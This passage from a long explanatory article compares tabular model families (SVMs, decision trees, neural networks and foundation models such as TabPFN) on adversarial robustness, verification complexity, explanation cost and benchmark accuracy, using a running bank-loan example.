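The tree ranks above the SVM in the first column and below it in the other two. Changing one threshold is also enough to alter the order, even if every model's family stays the same. If the bank moves the tree's debt threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the applicant's distance becomes 0.4 in every column and the tree moves from second or third place to first. An applicant with a debt of 0.89 would then be 0.01 from refusal.

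If a linear SVM and the logistic regression have the same weights and constant, they have the same distance for every applicant, because the formula uses nothing else. The two families can differ only in the weights that training tends to produce, which also depend on the training settings. Kantchelian and colleagues trained two logistic regressions to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, each with an error of 1.5%. The one whose training favoured having few nonzero weights was much easier to fool, which the researchers attribute to large weights on a small number of pixels.

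A model's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness. Multiplying the logistic model's weights and constant by ten raises the applicant's probability of approval from 62% to over 99%, but the distance to the decision boundary is still 0.167.

No useful classifier can be robust at every input. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade. Two students with almost the same grade can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, whatever kind of model applies the rule. Proofs of robustness therefore concern particular cases or regions of the input.

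### What regularisation does for an SVM

The belief that SVMs are robust by design has a theorem behind it. Training an SVM minimises its errors on the training cases plus a penalty, c times the size of the weight vector. This penalty is a form of regularisation, usually justified as a way to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this training problem is equivalent to one with no penalty, in which an adversary can move the training cases by a total of at most c and the developer minimises the worst resulting error.

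The proof uses the fact that an SVM's loss on a misclassified case grows in proportion to how far the case is on the wrong side of the boundary. The adversary can therefore do no better than use the whole budget on one case that is already misclassified. This raises the loss by c times the size of the weights, which is exactly the penalty. The theorem assumes that no straight line separates the training classes perfectly, so that there is always a misclassified case to attack.

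This guarantee is weaker than one of robust accuracy because all the training cases share one budget. With 1,000 past borrowers and c = 1, the adversary can move one borrower by 1 or all of them by 0.001 each, whereas a test of robust accuracy would let the adversary move every borrower by 1. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they consider it overly conservative to assume worst-case changes to every case at once. Their result helps explain why regularised SVMs cope well with scattered noise, but it does not show that these models withstand someone who manipulates each application.

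For kernel SVMs, the theorem applies to changes in feature space, a transformed space in which the kernel's similarity is an ordinary inner product. With an RBF kernel, the training classes are always separable in that space, so the theorem gives only an upper bound on the worst-case error instead of an exact equivalence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) identifies the restriction to feature space as a limitation of the theorem.

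The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because Xu and colleagues also bound how far a small change to the input can move a case in feature space. For an RBF kernel, a change of length r moves the case by √(2 − 2e^(−γr²)). The applicant's SVM score is 0.172 and the weight vector has length 1.19 in feature space, so no change shorter than 0.102 can alter the decision. This is close to the true straight-line distance of 0.112. But the guarantee depends heavily on γ. With γ = 100 and the same ratio of score to weight length, the guaranteed distance would shrink to 0.010.

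Yadav and colleagues found in experiments that kernel machines resisted attacks better than normally trained neural networks. They left it to future work to prove why.

### Which models can be checked exactly

Verification means proving that a trained model has some property for every input in a given range. For robustness, the property is that no change within the budget alters the decision. For a linear model, the formula above is enough. For a single tree, a program goes through the leaves and checks which ones the changed input could reach, which takes very little time even with 5,000 leaves.

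Adding trees together makes the problem much harder. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this using 3-SAT, a classic puzzle about whether a group of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a required position for each, and is met if at least one of them is in its required position.

The proof uses one small tree for each condition in a 3-SAT puzzle. With 13 conditions, each tree adds 1 to the score if its condition holds and −13 if it fails. The total is 13 when all the conditions hold, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 when any of them fails. A fast way to tell whether such an ensemble can ever give a positive score would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard.

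Tree ensembles are hard to verify when their trees combine several features. A stump is a tree that splits only once, on a single feature, and ensembles of stumps are easy to verify when the limit on input changes applies to each feature separately. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, find the worst change to each feature on its own and add up the effects. An ensemble of stumps is also a generalised additive model with one step-shaped curve per feature, so people can read it as well as verify it.

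Verifying neural networks with hidden units like those in the bank's network is also NP-hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that each hidden unit is either active or inactive, and that once those states are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of states. The bank's network has two hidden units and so at most four combinations to check, but a network with 300 has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

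Simplifying the network in other ways doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-hard for networks only four units wide, even if the check allows some tolerance. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, show that a verification problem is also NP-hard for networks whose units take only two values.

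These are worst-case results, and many real models are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. They applied it to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 hidden units each. They proved, among other properties, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

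Verification tools have since become much more powerful, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as still challenging. In experiments on four image tasks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier limited to 45 seconds per query timed out on 1% to 5% of queries.

Results for tree ensembles are similar. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated exact distances for an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 trees, but when they retrained it to resist changes to a few pixels, the same solver had not finished after a day. Chandra and colleagues look for a different fault, the glitch, in which a small, steady increase in one feature flips the answer and then flips it back. Finding glitches is NP-hard even for trees of depth 4, but their program could usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within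 about an hour and a half. In a breast cancer model, it found a narrow range in which the predicted risk of malignancy dropped and then rose again as the cells became more deformed. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

The lack of an exact method can also distort comparisons between model families. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated exact distances for their tree ensembles but had to use a best-effort search for their RBF-kernel SVM and neural network. Such a search finds a change that works but may miss a smaller one, so it can make a model look more robust than it is.

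### Training for a guarantee

Developers can also train a model so that a quick check succeeds more often. For a tree ensemble, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst leaf value that any allowed change to the input could reach in each tree, then add up these values. If the total still gives the right class, the case is certainly robust. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive, because a single change may be unable to reach all the worst leaves at once. Their training method minimises an error calculated from this cautious total.

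The table shows their results for three tabular datasets. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows changes of up to 30% of a feature's range. An exact solver calculated the robust accuracies, so they do not depend on the skill of an attacker.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary trees: accuracy | Ordinary trees: robust accuracy | Robust trees: accuracy | Robust trees: robust accuracy |
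|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% | 19.0% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 96.6% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 78.7% |

On the breast cancer data, two boosted tree ensembles with identical accuracy differ in robust accuracy by 74 percentage points, so no single robustness rating for boosted trees could describe both.

For neural networks, one approach is to limit how fast the scores can change. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks whose outputs never change by more than the input does. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a distance within which the decision cannot change, without any search. In the bank's network, if no feature changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most 2ε for any input, so a score of 0.10 guarantees a distance of at least 0.05. Here the guaranteed distance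 equals the true one, but for larger networks it is usually smaller.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with certified networks on images because there were no established tabular benchmarks for such networks. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the trees had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 25.3%, compared with 32.0% for the best network in the comparison. On pictures of clothing, the trees reached 76.8% and the best network 69.3%. These results date from 2019, and the tree method is not mainly meant for images, so they are weak evidence about which family would do better on loan records today.

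### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the table above, robust training lowered the trees' accuracy on two datasets but not on the third. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each case belongs to class +1 or −1. The first feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also thousands of other features, each almost useless on its own. For example, there might be 10,000 of them, each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. The sign of their average matches the class more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise.

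If an adversary now changes every feature by 0.06, the weak features average 0.03 in the wrong direction and look exactly like those of the other class. The first feature barely changes.

The first feature is misleading in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of cases, so it must contradict the first feature in at least four-fifths of the misleading ones. The adversary takes a case where the first feature is right and shifts the weak features so that it looks like a misleading case. The classifier then contradicts the first feature at least four-fifths of the time and gets the answer wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

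This limit holds for every classifier, regardless of its model family or the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that on data like this, an ordinary linear SVM with weights of fixed size has over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Limiting the size of an SVM's weights therefore does not protect it when the adversary can change every feature of every case. They note that the proof adapts easily to logistic regression.

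Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images differ because their classes are well separated. If any two cases from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. A change smaller than r leaves the correct class nearest, so accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100%.

They then measured the gaps in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest test and training images from different classes differed by 0.220 in at least one pixel value, while the usual budget is 0.031. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with the same usual budget, the smallest such gap was 0.110 after they removed three faulty images. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, by contrast, the classes overlap.

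Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while they measured only the images in the datasets. The smallest gap between classes can only shrink as a dataset grows. The theorem shows only that a good classifier exists, and a developer would need to know the full extent of each class to build the one in the proof. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained still lost accuracy as they became more robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the loss of accuracy has shrunk in recent models but is still substantial.

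Neither argument applies easily to lending. Two borrowers can have the same income and debt, and one repays while the other defaults. The gap between the classes is then zero, so Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Tsipras and colleagues' construction allows for such overlap, but a small change does that much damage only when there are many weak features. With nine weak features instead of 10,000, each would have to average 1 for the classifier to reach the same accuracy, and the adversary would have to change every feature by two standard deviations.

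*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models, on data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. It proves that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs even with unlimited data, so the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not limited to one contrived example.

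Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more favourable result for models flexible enough to draw any boundary. They compare the most robust boundary for a budget ε with the most accurate one. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. The classes may overlap, but the data must vary continuously, which rules out Tsipras and colleagues' two-valued first feature. The result doesn't limit the number of cases that fall between the two boundaries.

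Morris and colleagues take up Nakkiran's earlier suggestion that robustness conflicts with simplicity more than with accuracy. If so, small trees and linear models may lose more accuracy than flexible models when developers make them robust. But flexible models need data to find the right boundary, and the amount required in Morris and colleagues' proof grows very quickly with the number of features. At a budget of 0.1, a mid-range version of this requirement is roughly 10,000 cases for two features and 10⁴⁰ for twenty.

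## What can be proved about explanations and their cost

Explainability has no agreed unit, but some questions people ask about a decision have exact answers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues chose three of these in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) and proved how much computation each one needs for different types of model. They count one type of model as more interpretable than another if answering the questions about it takes less computation.

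### Three questions about a loan

The results cover models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having savings, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant who has all three gets 6 points, so the bank approves the loan.

- *What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?* Losing any one item leaves at least 3 points, so it takes two changes, such as losing the job and the home.
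- *What is the smallest set of features that fixes the decision?* The job is enough, because it brings 3 points whatever the other answers are.
- *How many possible applicants get the same decision?* Five of the eight do: the four with a job, and the one with a home and savings but no job.

A decision tree can make exactly the same decisions. It approves anyone with a job, and approves the rest only if they have both a home and savings.

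With three features, a clerk can answer every question by listing the eight possible applicants. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰, too many to list, so even a computer needs a shortcut. For the points system, the first two questions can be answered by ranking the features by how much they contribute to the decision. The computer starts with the largest contributions, changing them to reverse the decision or keeping them to guarantee it. Ranking does not help with the third question, because the count depends on which combinations add up to 3.

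The tree makes it easy to count the five approved applicants, because the "job" leaf covers four and the other "approve" leaf covers one. The smallest change that would turn an approval into a refusal is also easy to find, by going through the "refuse" leaves as in a robustness check. But finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision can be hard in a large tree, because whether one feature matters depends on which others are kept.

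Barceló and colleagues proved the following results, which also cover the simpler task of checking an already proposed set of features. Their tree-like models are a slightly broader class than decision trees, but the one hardness result in that column also holds for ordinary decision trees.

| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
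| Smallest set of features that fixes it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a proposed set of features fix it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of inputs with a positive answer | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time are usually practical to solve.

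A proposed answer to an *NP-complete* problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. For example, one run of a network is enough to check whether a given change to three features reverses its decision, but finding those three features may take a very long search.

For *coNP-complete* problems, a "no" answer is the one that is quick to check. One applicant who has all the proposed features but gets the other decision is enough to disprove the proposed reason, but showing that no such applicant exists is hard.

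In a *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problem, the computer must both find a small set of features and confirm that no values of the remaining features would change the decision. *#P-complete* problems require counting all the solutions, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These rankings rest on widely held but unproven assumptions, such as that P and NP are different.

Linear SVMs and logistic regression with a fixed cut-off count as linear models here. The results do not cover SVMs with an RBF kernel.

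Neural networks are never easier to explain than decision trees or linear models, but which of those two is easier depends on the question. Linear models are easier when a customer wants the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, while trees are easier when an auditor wants to know what share of possible applicants with a certain feature the model would approve. That share weights every combination of the other features equally, so it may differ from the share among real applicants.

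Networks rank last partly because of how the families are defined. A linear model is a network with no hidden layers, so a fast method for all networks would also work for linear models. The ranking is therefore based on the hardest models in each family.

Counting is classed as equally hard for linear models and networks, but linear models allow two shortcuts. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's points system, a computer can count quickly by keeping a table of running totals. For other linear models, a fast method gives a close approximation. Under the usual assumptions, neither shortcut works for networks in general.

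Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change can be harder to find in deeper networks. Under a further assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, finding it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof needs a wide gap in depth, so it doesn't show that each extra layer makes a network harder to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this type of analysis to ensembles, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to additive models.

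### Conditions that a tree's decision does not need

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path to the leaf. Even the bank's three-leaf tree for income and debt shows a problem with this. An applicant with debt 0.3 and income 0.1 is refused, and the path reads "debt at most 0.6 and income at most 0.2".

The first condition is unnecessary, because the tree would also reject this applicant if their debt were above 0.6. An applicant who read the path as a list of reasons might conclude that their low debt had counted against them.

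Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many more conditions than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a tree must refuse anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs. It tests for the signs one at a time, so an applicant whose only warning sign is tested last follows a path with 20 conditions, although that sign alone explains the refusal. Better training can't prevent this, because every tree that makes these decisions has such a path.

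They then measured how common unnecessary conditions are, using two tree-learning programs on public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths had at least one unnecessary condition with a program designed to build interpretable trees, and 46.9% did with an older program. On a lending dataset, the first program built a tree with 23 paths. Of these, 73% had unnecessary conditions, and those paths covered 80% of all possible inputs. On a thyroid dataset, the older program produced a path of length 40 for which five or six features were enough.

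A program can easily remove the unnecessary conditions by dropping one at a time and checking whether a leaf with a different answer becomes reachable. If one does, the program puts the condition back. This took on average 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program's trees and 0.29 seconds for the second's.

The result is a reason from which nothing more can be removed, though a shorter one may exist. For the applicant with a job, a home and savings, a program that drops the job first ends up with "home and savings" and can't drop either of those, even though "job" alone would have been enough. Finding the shortest reason every time is the NP-complete problem in the table.

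Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But a path with unnecessary conditions is still true, and a person can still use it to retrace the decision. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), the same researchers describe a tree that predicts someone will play tennis because the humidity is high and the sky is overcast. The overcast sky alone is enough for that prediction, but few readers would struggle with both conditions. Unnecessary conditions are a more serious problem in long paths, and in letters that have to tell a customer the actual reasons for a refusal.

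### Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

The DARPA chart shows explainability falling as performance rises. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) examine this supposed trade-off without defining interpretability. They assume only that people can sort the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from a smaller collection.

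The lowest training error in the smaller collection can't be below the lowest in the full one, because every model in the smaller collection is also in the full one. Error on new cases can be higher or lower, because it has two parts: the error of the best model in the collection, and the extra error from having to choose a model using a limited sample. A smaller collection can't lower the first part, but it often lowers the second, because there are fewer ways to overfit.

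Suppose the best model in the full collection has an error of 10% and the best interpretable one has 12%. With 500 past borrowers, choosing from a limited sample adds 6 percentage points for the full collection and 2 for the interpretable one. A standard upper bound on this extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the extra error itself shrinks at that rate, the totals are:

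| Past borrowers | Full collection | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| 2,000 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 50,000 | 10.6% | 12.2% |

The requirement improves accuracy for the small lender and reduces it for the large one, although both have the same kind of models and borrowers. So the theory doesn't support the claim that the requirement always reduces accuracy, or that it never does. The theory also assumes that people decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data, an assumption a developer violates by training a model and then deciding that it looks readable enough.

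Requiring a model to be interpretable can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that gives a positive answer when every condition in at least one of three lists is met. People can read such a rule, but no fast method can always find one that fits the data, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. A computer can quickly find an equivalent rule made up of groups of three conditions, where at least one condition in each group must be met. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are up to 64,000 such groups to choose from, so the result may be much harder to read.

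### The Rashomon set

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising when no accurate model is interpretable. One argument that an accurate and interpretable model often exists goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001, he observed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

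Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalized the observation in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set. If the ratio is large, the set is more likely to contain a simple model.

They illustrate this with a set of 100,000 models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple and are spread among the rest like a random sample, the chance that none of the simple ones is that good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are that good, about 5,000 would have to be simple to make the chance as low.

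Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They also give more natural conditions under which a large Rashomon set contains a simple model. Every complex model must have a simple one close to it, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in its error.

A developer can't fully check this in advance, because the guarantee about performance concerns models that are good on the whole population and the developer sees only a sample. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several standard methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, so it is worth looking for an interpretable model.

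Noisy labels strengthen the case for looking for a simpler model. In lending, labels are noisy because two similar borrowers may have different luck. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simpler one on 12%. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises their expected errors to 26% and 27.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so with a tolerance of 1.5 points, the simpler model joins the Rashomon set.

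Noise also affects what developers do. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe the process in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. The gap between training and test performance therefore tends to widen.
3. Developers notice the gap and switch to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of these simpler models is close to the best of them.

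They proved the last step for trees by assuming that the leaves of good trees classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some features are too weak to produce a good tree on their own. In experiments, adding noise reduced the tree depth that gave the best validation results. But they acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Their conclusion that it is a "false premise" to expect black-box models to be more accurate in high-stakes fields therefore goes further than their proofs.

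The argument does not guarantee that a good interpretable model exists for a particular dataset, or that anyone can find it in reasonable time. A "nearly as good" model can also be worse by as much as the tolerance allows. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the simpler model in the example is still 2 points worse when judged against the correct labels. Two models with the same accuracy may also treat individuals differently. If each misclassifies 10% of applicants, they can disagree on up to 20%, so replacing a network with an equally accurate tree could change who gets a loan.

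Rudin and colleagues argue that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. They also point out that an interpretable model helps developers find faults in their data, and that correcting those faults can raise accuracy. The theory above leaves out this benefit because it treats the dataset as fixed.

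### Typical cases and human readers

The complexity results describe the hardest cases in each family, and everyday cases may be much easier. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that modern programs for a standard NP-complete problem routinely handle millions of variables. For random forests, exact explanations have even been faster to compute than approximate ones. For large neural networks, exact explanations remain difficult to compute, as do robustness proofs.

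Computing time is also a poor guide to how easily a person can follow a model, since a computer can answer some of these questions quickly even for a tree too large to read. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions depend on people. User studies are needed to find out whether readers understand a tree or do better with a shorter reason.

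The exact questions also leave out what an answer means to the person who receives it. Under the points system, an applicant with a home but no job or savings has 2 points and is refused. Either finding a steady job or opening a savings account would reverse the decision. Each counts as one change, but opening the account may be far easier for the applicant.

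## Benchmarks: how accurate each family is

Benchmarks give a lender a rough idea of how much accuracy, if any, it would lose on its own data by choosing a readable model, which it can't work out from theory. In these benchmarks, researchers train several types of model on the same collection of datasets and compare their errors on cases held back from training.

### How benchmarks compare models

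Most benchmarks use cross-validation, in which researchers divide each dataset into several parts and repeat the test with a different part held back each time, so the result depends less on how the data is split. They also tune each model by trying many settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and keeping those that do best on separate validation cases. Tuning can change which family scores higher, because a well-tuned model can beat a poorly tuned one from a family that is usually more accurate.

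Scores are hard to average across datasets because an accuracy of 75% may be excellent on one dataset and worse than always guessing the most common class on another. Many researchers therefore rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. They use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance, then a Nemenyi test to find which pairs of models differ. Other benchmarks use Elo ratings, as in chess, which are based on how often each model beats each of the others. A lead of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

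Ranks and Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, and neither do the experts' star ratings. Suppose a neural network beats a tree ensemble by 0.1 percentage points on nine datasets and loses by 8 points on the tenth. The network's average rank is 1.1 and the ensemble's is 1.9, but the ensemble is 0.7 points more accurate on average. A lender whose data resemble the tenth dataset would get a much less accurate model by following the ranking.

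### Interpretable models against one another

In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of interpretable models. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets with two classes. Four methods were used for both tasks, so there were 12 in total. They evaluated each method on each of its datasets with four rounds of cross-validation, using both ordinary and shifted test data. This required about 14,000 evaluations and, with up to 50 settings tried for each, more than 700,000 training runs.

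In regression, the methods fell into a clear order. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of generalised additive model built from many small trees, ranked first. Three other flexible methods came next, including symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Single decision trees, ordinary linear models and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. A second model, given only a description of a dataset, could usually estimate how far one method would beat another. As expected, linear methods did worse on less linear data.

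In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did worst on most datasets. Logistic regression, both kinds of decision tree, nearest neighbours and a neural version of the additive model had results that overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. Sorting the datasets by size, class balance or the overlap between classes didn't produce a ranking either. The only visible pattern was that logistic regression did relatively better and ordinary trees relatively worse when a single feature separated the classes well.

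Failing to find an order doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. There were fewer classification datasets than regression ones, and the main score was F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the model flags. F1 moves in jumps on small test sets, but the overlap remained when Billa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a smoother score based on predicted probabilities. For classification problems such as approving a loan or diagnosing a disease, they advise training several models and comparing them.

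The study includes neither SVMs nor ordinary neural networks, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, comparing seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. However, 20 datasets is a small sample, and black boxes could still be more accurate on some of them without contradicting that conclusion.

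Comparisons by a method's own developers need extra caution. The developers of the neural additive model that Billa and colleagues tested had reported that it could beat explainable boosting machines. Billa and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute the difference to a setting in the earlier test that stopped the boosting machines from using pairs of features.

### From random forests to foundation models

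The best-known early benchmark, *Do we need hundreds of classifiers to solve real world classification problems?* (Fernández-Delgado et al., 2014), tested 179 classifiers on 121 datasets and ranked SVMs near the top. The best random forest averaged 94.1% of the highest accuracy any classifier reached on each dataset, and an SVM with an RBF kernel averaged 92.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

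*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly of about 10,000 rows. It found that the tree ensembles were more accurate, partly because the neural networks had trouble learning irregular patterns. Boosted trees were the standard recommendation for tabular data for several years.

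Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks. To build one, developers pretrain a large neural network, often on millions of artificial tables. A lender, for example, can then give the network its records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and the network makes a prediction without adjusting its weights to the lender's data. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version of the company's TabPFN was the first such model to outperform tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

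The figures below come from *TabPFN-3.5*, a September 2026 report by Prior Labs. They cover TabArena, a benchmark of 51 hand-picked datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. CatBoost and LightGBM are boosted-tree programs, and RealMLP is an improved version of the ordinary multilayer network. "Tuned" here also includes combining the models from several settings. Improvability is the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is below a given model's error, averaged over the datasets, so lower is better.

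| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | foundation model with extra computation | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM | foundation model from Google | 1780 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned | neural network | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1394 | 16.1% |
| CatBoost, default settings | boosted trees | 1355 | 16.9% |
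| RealMLP, default settings | neural network | 1217 | 19.8% |

TabPFN-3.5 leads tuned CatBoost by 472 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 94% of the time. Based on the improvability figures, however, its error is only roughly 10% lower. On yes-or-no problems, error is the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, so a lender whose boosted trees have an AUC of 0.80 might expect about 0.82 from TabPFN-3.5. This is approximate because averages of percentages don't combine exactly.

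Elo and error can also rank models differently. TabFM has a worse Elo rating than TabPFN-3.5 but a better (lower) improvability. Prior Labs attribute most of the remaining gap in improvability to two datasets on which the AUC is already above 0.997. Raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error, although few users would notice.

Whether neural networks or boosted trees score higher depends on tuning. With default settings, CatBoost (boosted trees) leads RealMLP (a neural network) by 138 Elo points, but after tuning RealMLP leads by 80. Tuning took about 49 minutes per 1,000 training rows for RealMLP and 22 for CatBoost. TabPFN-3.5 needed less than two seconds.

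Prior Labs sells TabPFN, and five of the seven researchers who created TabArena are on its list of contributors. The benchmark's results are public, which makes errors easier to find, but independent tests are still valuable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested a rival foundation model, TabICLv2, against CatBoost on four collections of classification datasets. TabICLv2 was 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate, but the study limited the training data to 1,600 rows and so did not test larger datasets.

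The lead is also less secure on the kinds of data that many high-stakes users have. A hospital may want predictions for patients from a clinic that supplied no training data, and a bank always uses past loans to predict future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes both situations. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on it overall, but that tuned neural networks still lead on new groups, later time periods and large datasets. Among datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on new groups and later periods.

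*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a more even split, using far more datasets. The team, from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, collected 3,030 datasets and ran every model without tuning. Of the 1,815 datasets small enough for the older TabPFN version they used, TabPFN scored best on 34.5%, neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. They conclude that there is no dominant winner.

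That near-tie probably overstates how well the networks and trees did, because Jiang and colleagues took the best score from several networks and from three boosted-tree programs, while TabPFN had a single entry. When each model was ranked separately, TabPFN clearly had the best average rank. A single split of each dataset into training and test data also leaves more room for luck than repeated cross-validation. With fewer than 50 datasets, the rankings varied so much that a network or boosted-tree model sometimes came first, so results from small benchmarks deserve less weight.

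Jiang and colleagues also looked for properties that favour each family. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets with many categorical features, and boosted trees on datasets with skewed features. These are differences between group averages and may not help anyone choose a model. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues tested hundreds of properties on the 51 TabArena datasets in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). After correcting for the number of properties tested, they found none that reliably explained when networks beat trees. Fifty-one datasets may be too few to detect such a pattern, but for now trying the models is a better way to choose between them than relying on a description of the data.

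### Where logistic regression and single trees stand

The TabPFN-3.5 tables leave out logistic regression, but Eisenberg and colleagues include it. The accuracies below are averages over the datasets in each collection, and the models used for comparison had fixed settings.

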